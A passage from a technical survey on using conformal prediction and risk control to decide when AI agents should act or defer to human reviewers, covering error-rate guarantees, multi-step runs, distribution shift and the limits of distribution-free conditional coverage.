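The rule also isn't much stricter than the budget requires. If the cases are independent and the confidence scores don't tie, the expected wrong-action rate is within $2/(n+1)$ of the budget, unless the agent could act on everything without exceeding it. But a small budget requires a large calibration set. Even with no wrong actions, the left side of the rule's inequality is $1/(n+1)$, so with a 1% budget and fewer than 99 calibration cases, the agent must always defer.

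Like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over queries and calibration sets, so the threshold one operator computes may still give an expected loss above the budget. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide whether a system should send out a language model's answer, abstain or escalate. The loss is 1 when the system sends out an unfactual answer and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee limits the share of all questions that receive an unfactual answer. During calibration, answers are checked automatically against reference answers, but the deployed system needs only a score computed from the model's outputs to make its decision.

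To make calibration more efficient and the threshold steadier, Pang and colleagues group the calibration cases into $G$ batches and either resample within each batch or take a randomly weighted average of its losses. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, both variants kept the measured risk within the budget. However, they leave more questions unanswered because the safety term becomes $1/(G+1)$. With 500 cases in 25 batches of 20, this term is 1/26, or 3.8%, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary method. An operator with a 3% risk budget would then have to abstain on every question, even if the model made no mistakes in calibration.

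### The error rate among acted-on cases

The earlier threshold, with 12 wrong actions in 500 cases, meets a 3% wrong-action budget. But if the agent acted on only 150 of those cases, 8% of its actions were wrong.

Researchers call answering some cases and abstaining on the rest *selective prediction*. The idea is older than language models, and the work that Lin and colleagues cite goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Operators often want to limit the error rate among acted-on cases to some level $\varepsilon$. Conformal risk control can't do this directly, because the rate is a ratio:

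$$\text{error rate among acted-on cases} = \frac{\text{wrong actions}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

Raising the threshold can't increase the number of mistakes, but it can raise the error rate because the agent takes fewer actions. Suppose the agent makes 12 mistakes in 150 actions, and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct actions. The agent still makes 12 mistakes, now in 100 actions, so the error rate rises from 8% to 12%. This happens when the agent's mistakes are among its most confident answers.

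Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the target as an average loss by giving each case a loss of 0 if the agent acts and is right, 1 if it acts and is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ if it defers. With automation rate $a$, the average is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong}) + \varepsilon(1-a) \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong})}{a} \le \varepsilon.$$

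When the threshold rises above a case's confidence, the loss falls from 1 to $\varepsilon$ if the answer was wrong, but rises from 0 to $\varepsilon$ if it was right. The proof of conformal risk control therefore fails, because it requires that a stricter threshold never raise the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that for some losses that violate this requirement, the expected loss gets arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

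The same paper suggests replacing each case's loss with its worst loss at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee, but it's useless here. A right answer would have a loss of $\varepsilon$ at every threshold, because the agent would defer at some stricter threshold. No case would have a loss below $\varepsilon$, so the average plus the safety term would always exceed $\varepsilon$ and the agent would never act. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder alternative that uses the worst *average* loss over stricter thresholds. Here, that would mean choosing the lowest threshold above which the calibration error rate never exceeds $\varepsilon$. This rule can be useful, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, so it doesn't hold for any particular calibration set size.

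### Testing a list of thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by treating each threshold as a hypothesis. The operator lists some thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the claim that the error rate among acted-on cases is above $\varepsilon$. If the agent acted on $m$ calibration cases and got $w$ wrong, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\varepsilon$:

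$$p = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,\varepsilon) \le w\big).$$

A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. Here is an invented example with 500 calibration cases and $\varepsilon = 10\%$:

| Threshold | Acted on | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.85 | 125 | 7 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 25% |

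Suppose the operator accepts a 10% chance, written $\delta$, of approving any bad threshold. As in the earlier comparison of five models, the simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. With four tests, a p-value must be at most 2.5%, so the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass and the agent acts on 100 of the 500 cases.

*Fixed-sequence testing* usually does better. The operator tests the thresholds in order from the strictest, each at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. In the example 0.85 passes too, so the agent acts on 125 cases. The 10% doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds, because the operator can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The operator must choose the order before looking at the calibration results.

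This guarantee makes the agent defer more often. At a threshold of 0.80 the observed error rate is 8%, but 150 cases aren't enough to rule out a true rate above 10%. The agent therefore acts on 25 fewer cases, deferring on 75% of all cases instead of the 70% it would defer on under an uncorrected rule. Starting with too strict a threshold is also a mistake, because a threshold with fewer than 22 acted-on cases fails this test even if every answer was right, and the procedure would stop at once. In their image classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 acted-on cases.

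In return, the operator gets a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold in use has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ among the cases the agent acts on. This is stronger than the bound on the average that conformal risk control provides, but it requires independent calibration cases, while conformal risk control needs only exchangeable ones.

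Angelopoulos seeks a less strict guarantee on the same error rate, one that holds on average. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set is at most $\varepsilon$. The true rate can exceed $\varepsilon$ by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. The threshold hardly moves if confidence ranks the answers well, but it can move a long way if the error rate stays close to $\varepsilon$ over a wide range of thresholds.

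In a test on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated allowance for this movement was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with the corrected one. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

The allowance is estimated from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves proof of the estimate's reliability to future work. The paper also subtracts the allowance directly from the accuracy among acted-on cases, but the inequality above requires dividing it by the automation rate first. For an agent that acts on 30% of cases, an allowance of 0.6 points becomes 2 points. This correction is small for a classifier that answers nearly everything but large for agents that mostly defer, and the acted-on error rate matters most for those agents.

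In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) also claim that their conformal abstention method has a distribution-free bound on the error rate among accepted answers. Ordinary conformal coverage doesn't guarantee such a bound, as the law results show, so their claim needs a separate argument like the ones above.

The method samples several answers to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and abstains if the spread across groups is above a calibrated cutoff. It also raises the score when the groups look unstable. In the paper's example, nine of ten samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia and one gives Canberra. The raw score of 0.55 is below the cutoff of 0.58, so the model would answer Sydney, but the adjustment raises the score to 0.62 and the model abstains. If all ten samples had given Sydney and formed one group,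 the raw score would have been 0. The adjustment multiplies the odds of the score, which leaves 0 unchanged, so the model would give the wrong answer under any cutoff that allows it to answer at all.

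## When the agent's runs stop resembling the calibration runs

Exchangeability can fail for agents within a run, where steps depend on each other, and between runs, when models, tools or users' requests change. The dependence within a run arises partly because the agent's actions change what it sees next. For example, a coding agent that edits the wrong file will spend its next step reading the resulting errors. The confidence threshold for deferring can also distort the calibration data. If reviewers see only the cases the agent defers, a calibration set built from their labels will contain only low-confidence cases and won't resemble the cases on which the agent acts.

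Dependence within a run is easier to handle than changes between runs, because whole runs can still be exchangeable. Each fix below for changes between runs either weakens the guarantee or requires extra information.

### From steps to whole runs

It's tempting to calibrate each step separately. Suppose a run has ten steps, and each step's prediction set contains the right action 95% of the time. In the worst case, the misses at different steps fall on different runs, and the share of runs without a miss is only

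$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 50\%.$$

Suppose a run has ten steps, and the prediction set at each step contains the correct answer in 95% of runs. The share of runs with no misses is $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ if the steps miss independently, 95% if all the misses fall on the same runs, and 50% if no two misses fall on the same run. The per-step guarantees are compatible with all three figures.

The Bonferroni correction would limit each step's error rate to 0.5%, which guarantees 95% coverage for the whole run however the errors at different steps are related. But with fewer than 199 calibration runs, each step's prediction set would have to contain every possible action.

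Calibrated probabilities for individual steps don't determine the probability that a whole run is right. If an agent is right 90% of the time at each of two steps, both steps can be right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of runs, depending on how often the errors coincide. Lin and colleagues show this with a counterexample, and they found correlated step errors in real runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Pooling all stages of a run could also hide overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

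Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoid the problem by giving each run a single score. In their system, a language model plans a robot's actions. At each step it proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. The robot then follows the single-answer rule, asking a person when the set contains several options. A run's nonconformity score is the worst score among its steps:

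$$S_i = \max_t \big(1 - \hat p(\text{right action at step } t)\big).$$

If the model gave the right actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the run's score is 0.4, one minus the lowest of them. Split conformal prediction turns these run scores into a threshold, which the robot uses at every step. A run's worst step score is within the threshold exactly when all its step scores are, so the guarantee covers all the steps together. It holds however the steps depend on each other, as with the debates among models.

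The robot's actions affect what it sees later, so a mistake takes it off the path of the calibration runs, in which every earlier action was correct. If the prediction set contains only the right action, the robot takes it. If the set also contains other actions, a person picks the right one. The run therefore leaves that path only when a set misses the right action, and such a run already counts as a failure. This argument requires that the person always choose correctly, and that the robot perceive objects correctly and carry out its actions successfully. The same guarantee doesn't hold for an operator whose reviewers sometimes approve the wrong option.

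Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences. With a 75% target, the robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added up the probabilities of the most likely options, needed help in every trial to plan equally well.

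Longer runs would probably make this worse, since each extra step is another chance for a bad score, which raises the threshold and enlarges every set. Someone also has to mark a right answer at each step of the calibration runs. Labelling 400 examples in the multi-step setting took about four hours, and a coding agent's runs can be far longer than runs that sort three objects.

### Locating the decisive error

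Treating a whole run as one case also helps find where a failed run went wrong. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for locating the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake from which the agent can't recover. The method returns an unbroken stretch of steps that contains this error with a chosen probability. A person can then inspect those steps, or the agent can restart from the first of them.

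A second language model rates how likely each step is to be the decisive error. In one version, a calibration run's score is the sum of these ratings from the first step up to the marked error, divided by the run's length. For a new failed run, the method returns the longest opening stretch whose score is within the threshold. Another version works backwards from the end, and a third returns the overlap of the two stretches. The usual proof applies if failed runs are exchangeable.

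The stretches can be long. On 184 real failed runs with human annotations, and with an 80% target, the best version excluded only about 31% of the steps. The position of the stretch also seems to depend more on where errors usually occur than on the judge's output. On maths problems, an untrained judge (GPT-4o-mini) picked the decisive step 11% of the time, no better than guessing, while a judge trained for the task picked it 73% of the time. Yet on runs whose errors came mostly early, the opening-stretch version excluded 64% and 71% of the steps in two agent systems with the untrained judge, and 65% and 63% with the trained one. Ordinary conformal sets benefited more from the trained judge, excluding 78% and 82%, but the steps they kept could be scattered across the run.

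Feng and colleagues suggest choosing a version based on where errors fall in the calibration set. This loses the guarantee, as does using calibration data to choose between models, so an operator should make the choice on separate runs.

They also restarted failed agents from the beginning of the stretch, with a description of the failed attempt added to the prompt. The agents then succeeded in 68% to 77% of cases, compared with 67% to 76% when they restarted from the single step the judge rated most suspicious. The differences are within the noise. The guarantee covers only the location of the original error, and the calibration set contains no runs like the second attempt.

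### Stages that can't be calibrated together

The worst-score method requires the scores from every step on a common set of runs. An operator who buys an agent's components from different vendors may have only a separate guarantee for each, or a log of which ones failed. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, asks what the operator can still guarantee about the whole run. (Li recommends the worst-score method where the scores are available.)

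Let $p_k$ be the probability that stage $k$'s prediction set misses the right answer. For two stages, the probability that at least one misses is

$$p_1 + p_2 - q_{12},$$

where $q_{12}$ is the probability that both miss. Without any information about $q_{12}$, the operator can still use $p_1+p_2$ as an upper bound. Overlapping misses make the true risk smaller.

For three or more stages, Li bounds the risk that a run fails by adding the stages' failure probabilities and subtracting only enough pairwise overlaps to link all the stages without forming a loop. Subtracting every pairwise overlap can give too low a figure. If three stages always fail on the same runs, with probability $p$, it gives $3p - 3p = 0$, but the true risk is $p$. Li's method subtracts two overlaps and gives $3p - 2p = p$, which is exact here. In general it gives only an upper bound, because pairwise overlaps don't determine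 the total risk. Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, but the whole run fails 73% of the time in one case and 96% in the other.

Li tested a two-stage security agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. Across six open models and two datasets, coverage for the whole run averaged 92.7% against a 90% target, and ranged from 89.4% to 96.2%. The average correlation between misses at the two stages was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. An earlier version of the experiment found an average of 0.78, but its second-stage labels were just the first-stage labels renamed, so the stages were bound to fail together.

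It takes a lot of data to benefit from the overlap. If both stages miss on one case in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 marked cases for a 95% chance of seeing this even once. Li checked the finished agents on marked cases outside the calibration set. With audits of 397 and 109 cases for the two datasets, the upper bound on the whole-run miss rate averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% from adding up the stages' error levels. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases it averaged 8.6%, though it stayed above 10% for some models on one dataset. With only separate bounds for the stages and their overlap, it averaged 9.9%, so the overlap gained almost nothing. (The 10% is an average over calibration sets, but the audit bounds apply to the particular agents tested, which is a stronger kind of claim.)

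All these bounds limit *miscoverage*, the share of runs in which some prediction set leaves out the right answer. Li points out that an operator can't observe this rate live, because computing it requires the right answers. The operator can observe the *escalation rate*, the share of runs in which the agent hands something to a human, for instance because a set doesn't contain exactly one answer. The two rates can differ greatly. Ren and colleagues' robot had a miscoverage limit of 25% and asked for help in 92% of trials.

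The security agent's escalation rate was probably close to its miscoverage rate, though Li doesn't report it. The agent's prediction sets almost never contained two answers, and about 4% were empty at each stage, nearly the same as the share that missed the correct answer. An operator therefore can't work out how many reviewers to hire from a miscoverage guarantee alone.

### When the mix of cases changes

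Even if every run gets a single score, the guarantee can fail when new runs come from a different source. In the 95/45 example, a tenth of queries were hard. If that share rises to half, overall coverage falls from 90% to 70%, even though the agent and the threshold are the same.

Li tested a much larger shift by calibrating the traffic classifier on one dataset and using it on the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 prediction sets contained the right answer, although in two tests the classifier still ranked it first about 78% of the time. The models had been nearly certain on familiar traffic, so calibration set a very high probability threshold for including an answer. In one test the threshold was 98.8%, and no right answer got above 86.6%. Li concludes that shift destroys calibrated confidence but not accuracy, but this fits only those two tests, since accuracy was below 30% in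 the other ten.

An agent that acts only on single-answer sets would have deferred almost every time, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. This failure is fairly safe, and an operator would notice it even without marked answers. But a safe failure isn't guaranteed. In the test with 96% empty sets, the other 4% contained only wrong answers. A shift that made the model confidently wrong would be more dangerous, because the agent would keep acting and its deferral rate might look normal.

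### Reweighting the calibration set

If the operator knows how the mix of queries has changed, the calibration cases can be reweighted to match it. Let $w(x)$ be the *likelihood ratio*, how common a query like $x$ is now divided by how common it was during calibration. The new threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i \le q\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i) + w(X_{n+1})} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

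The numerator is the total weight of the calibration cases with a score of at most $q$. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) gives the proof in a lemma adapted from Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). The proof starts from the full set of $n+1$ scores, without specifying which one belongs to the new case. Under exchangeability, each score has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the new one, but after a shift in the queries, the chances are proportional to the weights.

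Reweighting the calibration cases restores the marginal guarantee but makes the threshold less precise. In the example with half the queries now hard, each hard calibration case gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each easy one $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Out of 1,000 calibration cases, the 100 hard ones account for half the total weight. By a standard rule of thumb, the threshold is then about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted cases.

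The larger problem is that operators rarely know the ratio. They have to estimate it for queries written in ordinary language, and errors in the estimate affect coverage. Reweighting queries also doesn't help after a model update, because the update changes the scores for the same queries.

The ratio is known, for example, when the threshold itself causes the distortion. Suppose reviewers check every deferred case and a random tenth of the cases on which the agent acted. Giving each checked action a weight of ten and each deferral a weight of one restores the original mix. The random checks are essential because without them there would be no checked actions to weight.

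When the ratio is unknown, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, offer a bound on how much coverage can fall. The operator fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, write the guarantee as

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1}\in\mathcal C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

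Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the loss is zero whatever the weights.

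Suppose an operator has 500 runs from before a model update and 100 from after it. Assume the distance is 0.2 for each old run and zero for each new one. With equal weights, the possible loss is $500 \times 0.2/601$, or 16.6 points, so the guarantee for a 90% target falls to 73.4%. Reducing the weight of each old run to 0.1 cuts the loss to $50 \times 0.2/151$, or 6.6 points. Dropping the old runs removes the loss but leaves only 100 runs, which makes the threshold less precise.

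Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest giving recent data more weight. The operator doesn't know the distances, so the formula gives a usable number only if someone assumes a limit on them. It's best read as an explanation of why moderate shifts cause moderate losses and why old data should count for less.

### Adjusting the threshold as results arrive

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no estimate of the shift. It adjusts the error level after each case:

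$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With a 10% target and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the next error level by 0.9 points, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. Each success raises the level by 0.1 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

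$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The error level can't fall below $-\gamma$, because at a negative level the method returns every possible answer and so can't miss. If the level starts at 10%, the average miss rate is therefore at most 21% after 100 cases and 11.1% after 1,000. These limits hold for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses.

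The guarantee is also weak because it covers only the long-run average. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would satisfy it. The guarantee even allows a run of misses right after a model update, as long as later successes make up for it. The method also requires feedback on whether each set contained the correct answer, including when the agent acted without review.

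This feedback is easier to get when the task is to forecast a number that later becomes known. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, an ICML workshop paper, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) forecast hourly quality scores for 50 AI agents. The scores combine benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and software activity, so forecast intervals for them show how far an agent's score may move, not whether a particular answer is right. With an 80% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 81% of scores a day ahead and 79% three days ahead.

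New releases break exchangeability in these forecasts. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over two days, while the ordinary intervals kept their width and lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the ordinary ones. Exchangeability is doubtful even without releases, because day-ahead forecasts made an hour apart overlap by 23 hours, so their errors are likely to be similar.

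The average also hid differences between agents, although the paper's figures conflict. One set of results gives a mean coverage of 80.4% across the 50 agents, with five agents below 75%. In another, the 15 most volatile agents average 64.6%, with 11 of them below 75%, and the other 35 average 80%, which would put the overall mean at about 75%. In this second set, calibrating the volatile agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% but widened their intervals by 22%.

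## Why calibration data alone cannot certify each single answer

Separate calibration helped the volatile agents because they had their own past forecasts to calibrate on. A new query usually has no past cases, because nobody has asked exactly that question before. It may resemble past queries, but a method that makes no assumptions about the data can't rely on that resemblance.

### Coverage at every query

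Conditional coverage has to hold for each query separately, so the probability comes only from the draw of the calibration set and from any randomness in the right answer. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can promise this for every distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result for numerical answers: at almost every input that has probability zero, the prediction intervals have infinite length on average. (Probability zero is normal for continuous data. A random number between 0 and 1 always takes some value, but each exact value has probability zero.)

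Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, also cover finite lists of answers. Suppose a method has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every query, for every distribution of queries and answers. Their theorem then implies that for any query $x$ with probability zero and any candidate answer $y$,

$$\Pr\big(y \in \mathcal C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

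With four options and $\alpha = 0.1$, each option must be in the set at least 90% of the time, however implausible it is, so the average set has at least 3.6 options. The operator could do as well by ignoring the data and returning all four options 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the right answer to $x$ is B. The second is identical except that the right answer to $x$ is D. Since $x$ has probability zero, it never turns up in the calibration set, so the calibration data look the same in both worlds. The model's output for $x$ is also the same, so its confidence in B can't distinguish them. The method must therefore include D equally often in both worlds. It must include D at least 90% of the time in the second world, where D is right, so it must also do so in the first, where D is wrong.

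A rare type of query causes nearly the same problem. Suppose that refund requests under a forgotten policy make up a share $p$ of all queries. A calibration set of $n$ cases contains at least one such request with probability at most $np$. A method that guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ on these requests, whatever their correct answers are, must therefore include any given answer with probability at least $1-\alpha-np$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, 500 calibration cases and one such request per 100,000 queries, this lower bound is 89.5%.

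Tibshirani and colleagues reach the theorem through classical hypothesis testing. A prediction set keeps every candidate answer that a statistical test doesn't reject. Coverage requires that the test reject the right answer no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, here 10%. The sets are small only if the test often rejects wrong answers, which is called high power. Power is at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the hypothesis and the alternative, a result that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. Here that distance is zero because the two worlds produce the same data, so the test can reject a wrong answer no more than 10% of the time.

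This doesn't show that any real agent has poor coverage at a particular query. Conformal sets may work well for almost all the queries an operator receives, but guaranteeing this requires some support beyond the calibration data.

### Coverage over every large subset

An operator could perhaps settle for a weaker guarantee. Barber and colleagues consider coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ over every subset that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the queries. With $\delta = 10\%$, this would protect the hard queries in the 95/45 example and any other group that makes up a tenth of the queries, even if nobody had thought to define that group.

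There is an easy way to get this guarantee. For any subset with probability at least $\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \ge \delta \cdot \Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{query in the subset}),$$

so it's enough to keep the overall miss rate below $\alpha\delta$. For 95% coverage over every tenth of the queries, the operator needs 99.5% marginal coverage.

Unfortunately, nothing else works much better. For numerical answers and inputs that never repeat, Barber and colleagues prove that the average length of the intervals is at least

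$$\min_{0\le c\le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1-c\alpha\delta),$$

where $L(t)$ is the shortest average length with marginal coverage $t$ that someone who knew the distribution could achieve. Setting $c=1$ gives the easy method. Smaller values of $c$ describe a variant that uses an even stricter level but sometimes returns an empty set at random.

With a fixed threshold and one right answer per question, the queries whose prediction sets miss that answer form a subset with zero coverage. If they make up 2% of all queries, combining them with another 8% that are covered gives a tenth of the queries with only 80% coverage. For 90% coverage on every subset containing a tenth of the queries, the sets can miss the right answer on at most 1% of all queries.

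Such strict error levels can make an agent act much less often. An error level of 1% corresponds to 95% coverage over any group that makes up a fifth of the queries, but in the debates among three models, the agent acted only about a third as often at this level as at the 5% level. The guarantee is still an average, so with $\alpha = \delta = 10\%$, the sets can miss on every query in a group that makes up 1% of the total.

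### The probability that this answer is right

An operator may care less about a list of plausible answers than about the chance that the agent's own answer is right. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer to query $X$ is right and 0 if it's wrong, and let $\pi(x) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x)$. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, looks for a method that computes an interval $\hat C(x)$ from $n$ independent calibration cases such that

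$$\Pr\big(\pi(X_{n+1}) \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution.}$$

This is a modest request, since the interval only has to be right on average over queries. But Barber's theorem states that any such method also satisfies

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for every distribution in which no single case has positive probability. The outcome $Y_{n+1}$ is always 0 or 1, so the interval usually has to stretch to one end of the scale or the other.

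A second theorem gives the shortest possible average length. The table applies it to 90% intervals for an agent with the same accuracy on every query:

| Accuracy on every query | Average length of the interval is at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

These limits don't depend on $n$, so more calibration data doesn't help. The intervals can be short only when the agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Barber also constructs a method that approaches the limits if the success probabilities can be estimated well, so the limits aren't an artefact of the proof.

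To decide whether the agent may act, a lower bound on $\pi(x)$ would be enough. But a lower bound is just an interval that runs from some number up to 1, and it contains 0 only if that number is 0. It follows from the first theorem that

$$\Pr(\text{lower bound is above 0 and the answer is wrong}) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose an agent is right with probability 70% on every query, and $\alpha = 10\%$. Wherever the bound is positive, 30% of the answers are wrong, so it can be positive on at most a third of all queries. On the rest it must be zero, even with a million calibration cases. A nearest-neighbour bound that is positive on more queries has to rely on an assumption.

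The proof again compares two worlds that produce the same data. In one, a steady agent is right with probability 70% on every query. In the other, an erratic agent is always right on 70% of queries and always wrong on the other 30%, with no pattern to which are which. If no query repeats, the marked results of the two agents look alike. For the erratic agent, $\pi(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so the method's intervals must usually contain the actual outcome. Because the data look alike, its intervals for the steady agent must usually contain the actual outcome too.

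To make this rigorous, Barber draws a list of $M$ queries, fixes the outcome for each, and then samples cases from the list. With $n$ calibration cases, the chance of drawing any query twice is at most $n^2/M$. This bound is 1% for 500 calibration cases and a list of 25 million queries, and it approaches zero as the list grows.

### Repeated and never-repeated queries

When the same input recurs often, calibration data can bound how often the agent is right on it. Suppose an agent can state only five confidence values, and the operator wants to know how often it's right at each. With 1,000 calibration cases, 200 at each value, the operator can count the correct answers at each value. If 180 of the 200 answers at the top value were right, the exact binomial lower bound on the success rate is about 85%. This allows a 2% chance of error for each value, so all five bounds hold together with probability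 at least 90%. With 2,000 cases at the top value and the same observed success rate, the bound would rise to about 88.5%. The only assumption is that the cases are independent draws from the same source as the new one.

Suppose the operator wants the success rate for each *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A new query's embedding has almost certainly never occurred before, so the calibration data contains no successes or failures to count for it. The operator has to assume something about how success on similar texts relates to success on the new query.

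Distribution-free intervals for $\pi(x)$ can stay wide even when every embedding has some positive probability, as it might on a computer that stores only finitely many numbers. Lee and Barber (2021) show in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that the intervals' average length depends on the *effective support size* $M$, the smallest number of distinct inputs that account for most of the cases. If $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, the average length can't shrink towards zero. If $M$ is much smaller, the length can shrink in proportion to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. The threshold is $n^2$ because repeats come from pairs of cases. Among 500 cases there are about 125,000 pairs, so the operator would expect only 0.12 repeated pairs with a million equally likely queries, but about 12 with 10,000 queries.

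Useful intervals are possible in principle even when most queries never appear in the calibration set. Lee and Barber start with a guess at $\pi(x)$, for example from a trained model, and use the repeated queries to check it. For a query that appears twice, they subtract the guess from each outcome and multiply the two results. Random noise cancels on average, which leaves the squared error of the guess. If the guess is 70% everywhere, the product averages 0 for the steady agent and 0.21 for the erratic one. If the average squared error is small, the guess must be close to $\pi(x)$ for most queries, including those that never appeared.

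The method is more a proof of principle than a practical tool because its constants are large. With about 160,000 marked cases or fewer, its formula always gives a 90% interval that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Unmarked queries can't replace marked cases, because the lower limit on the interval's length stays the same even if the operator knows exactly how often each query occurs.

An operator can create repeats deliberately by running the agent twice on each calibration query. If the two runs are independent, the steady agent's results would disagree on 42% of queries and the erratic agent's never would. This seems an easy way to learn something that single runs can't show. But any resulting guarantee would still hold only on average over new queries, because nobody has marked a run on the new query itself.

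### Grouping scores into bins

If each run is reduced to a single confidence score, the operator needs to know only the success rate at each score, which is much less than knowing it for each query. This does not solve the problem, because a score that varies continuously never repeats either.

Two common recalibration methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes, and temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Both give different scores different new values, so scores that never repeated still don't. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that no method that keeps different scores different can guarantee, for every distribution and every original score, that its calibration error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Such a method can't even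 guarantee, with 90% probability, an error below 20 percentage points. Platt and temperature scaling may still work well on a particular agent, but only if its scores and outcomes follow the assumed curve closely enough.

Distribution-free calibration is possible only if the score has at most countably many values, meaning values one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Binning* achieves this by sorting scores into a fixed number of intervals and replacing each score with the success rate in its interval. For $B$ bins, with $N_b$ calibration cases in bin $b$, Gupta and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the error in every bin is at most

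$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b \ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b},$$

where $\hat V_b$ is the variance of the outcomes in the bin. In the example with five confidence values, this gives 14 points for the top value. The exact binomial bound is tighter at this sample size, since it lies only about five points below the observed 90%.

More bins mean finer distinctions but fewer cases in each. The next table shows exact binomial bounds for 1,000 calibration cases spread evenly over the bins, with 90% of the answers right in each and a 10% chance that any bound is too high:

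| Bins | Cases in each | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
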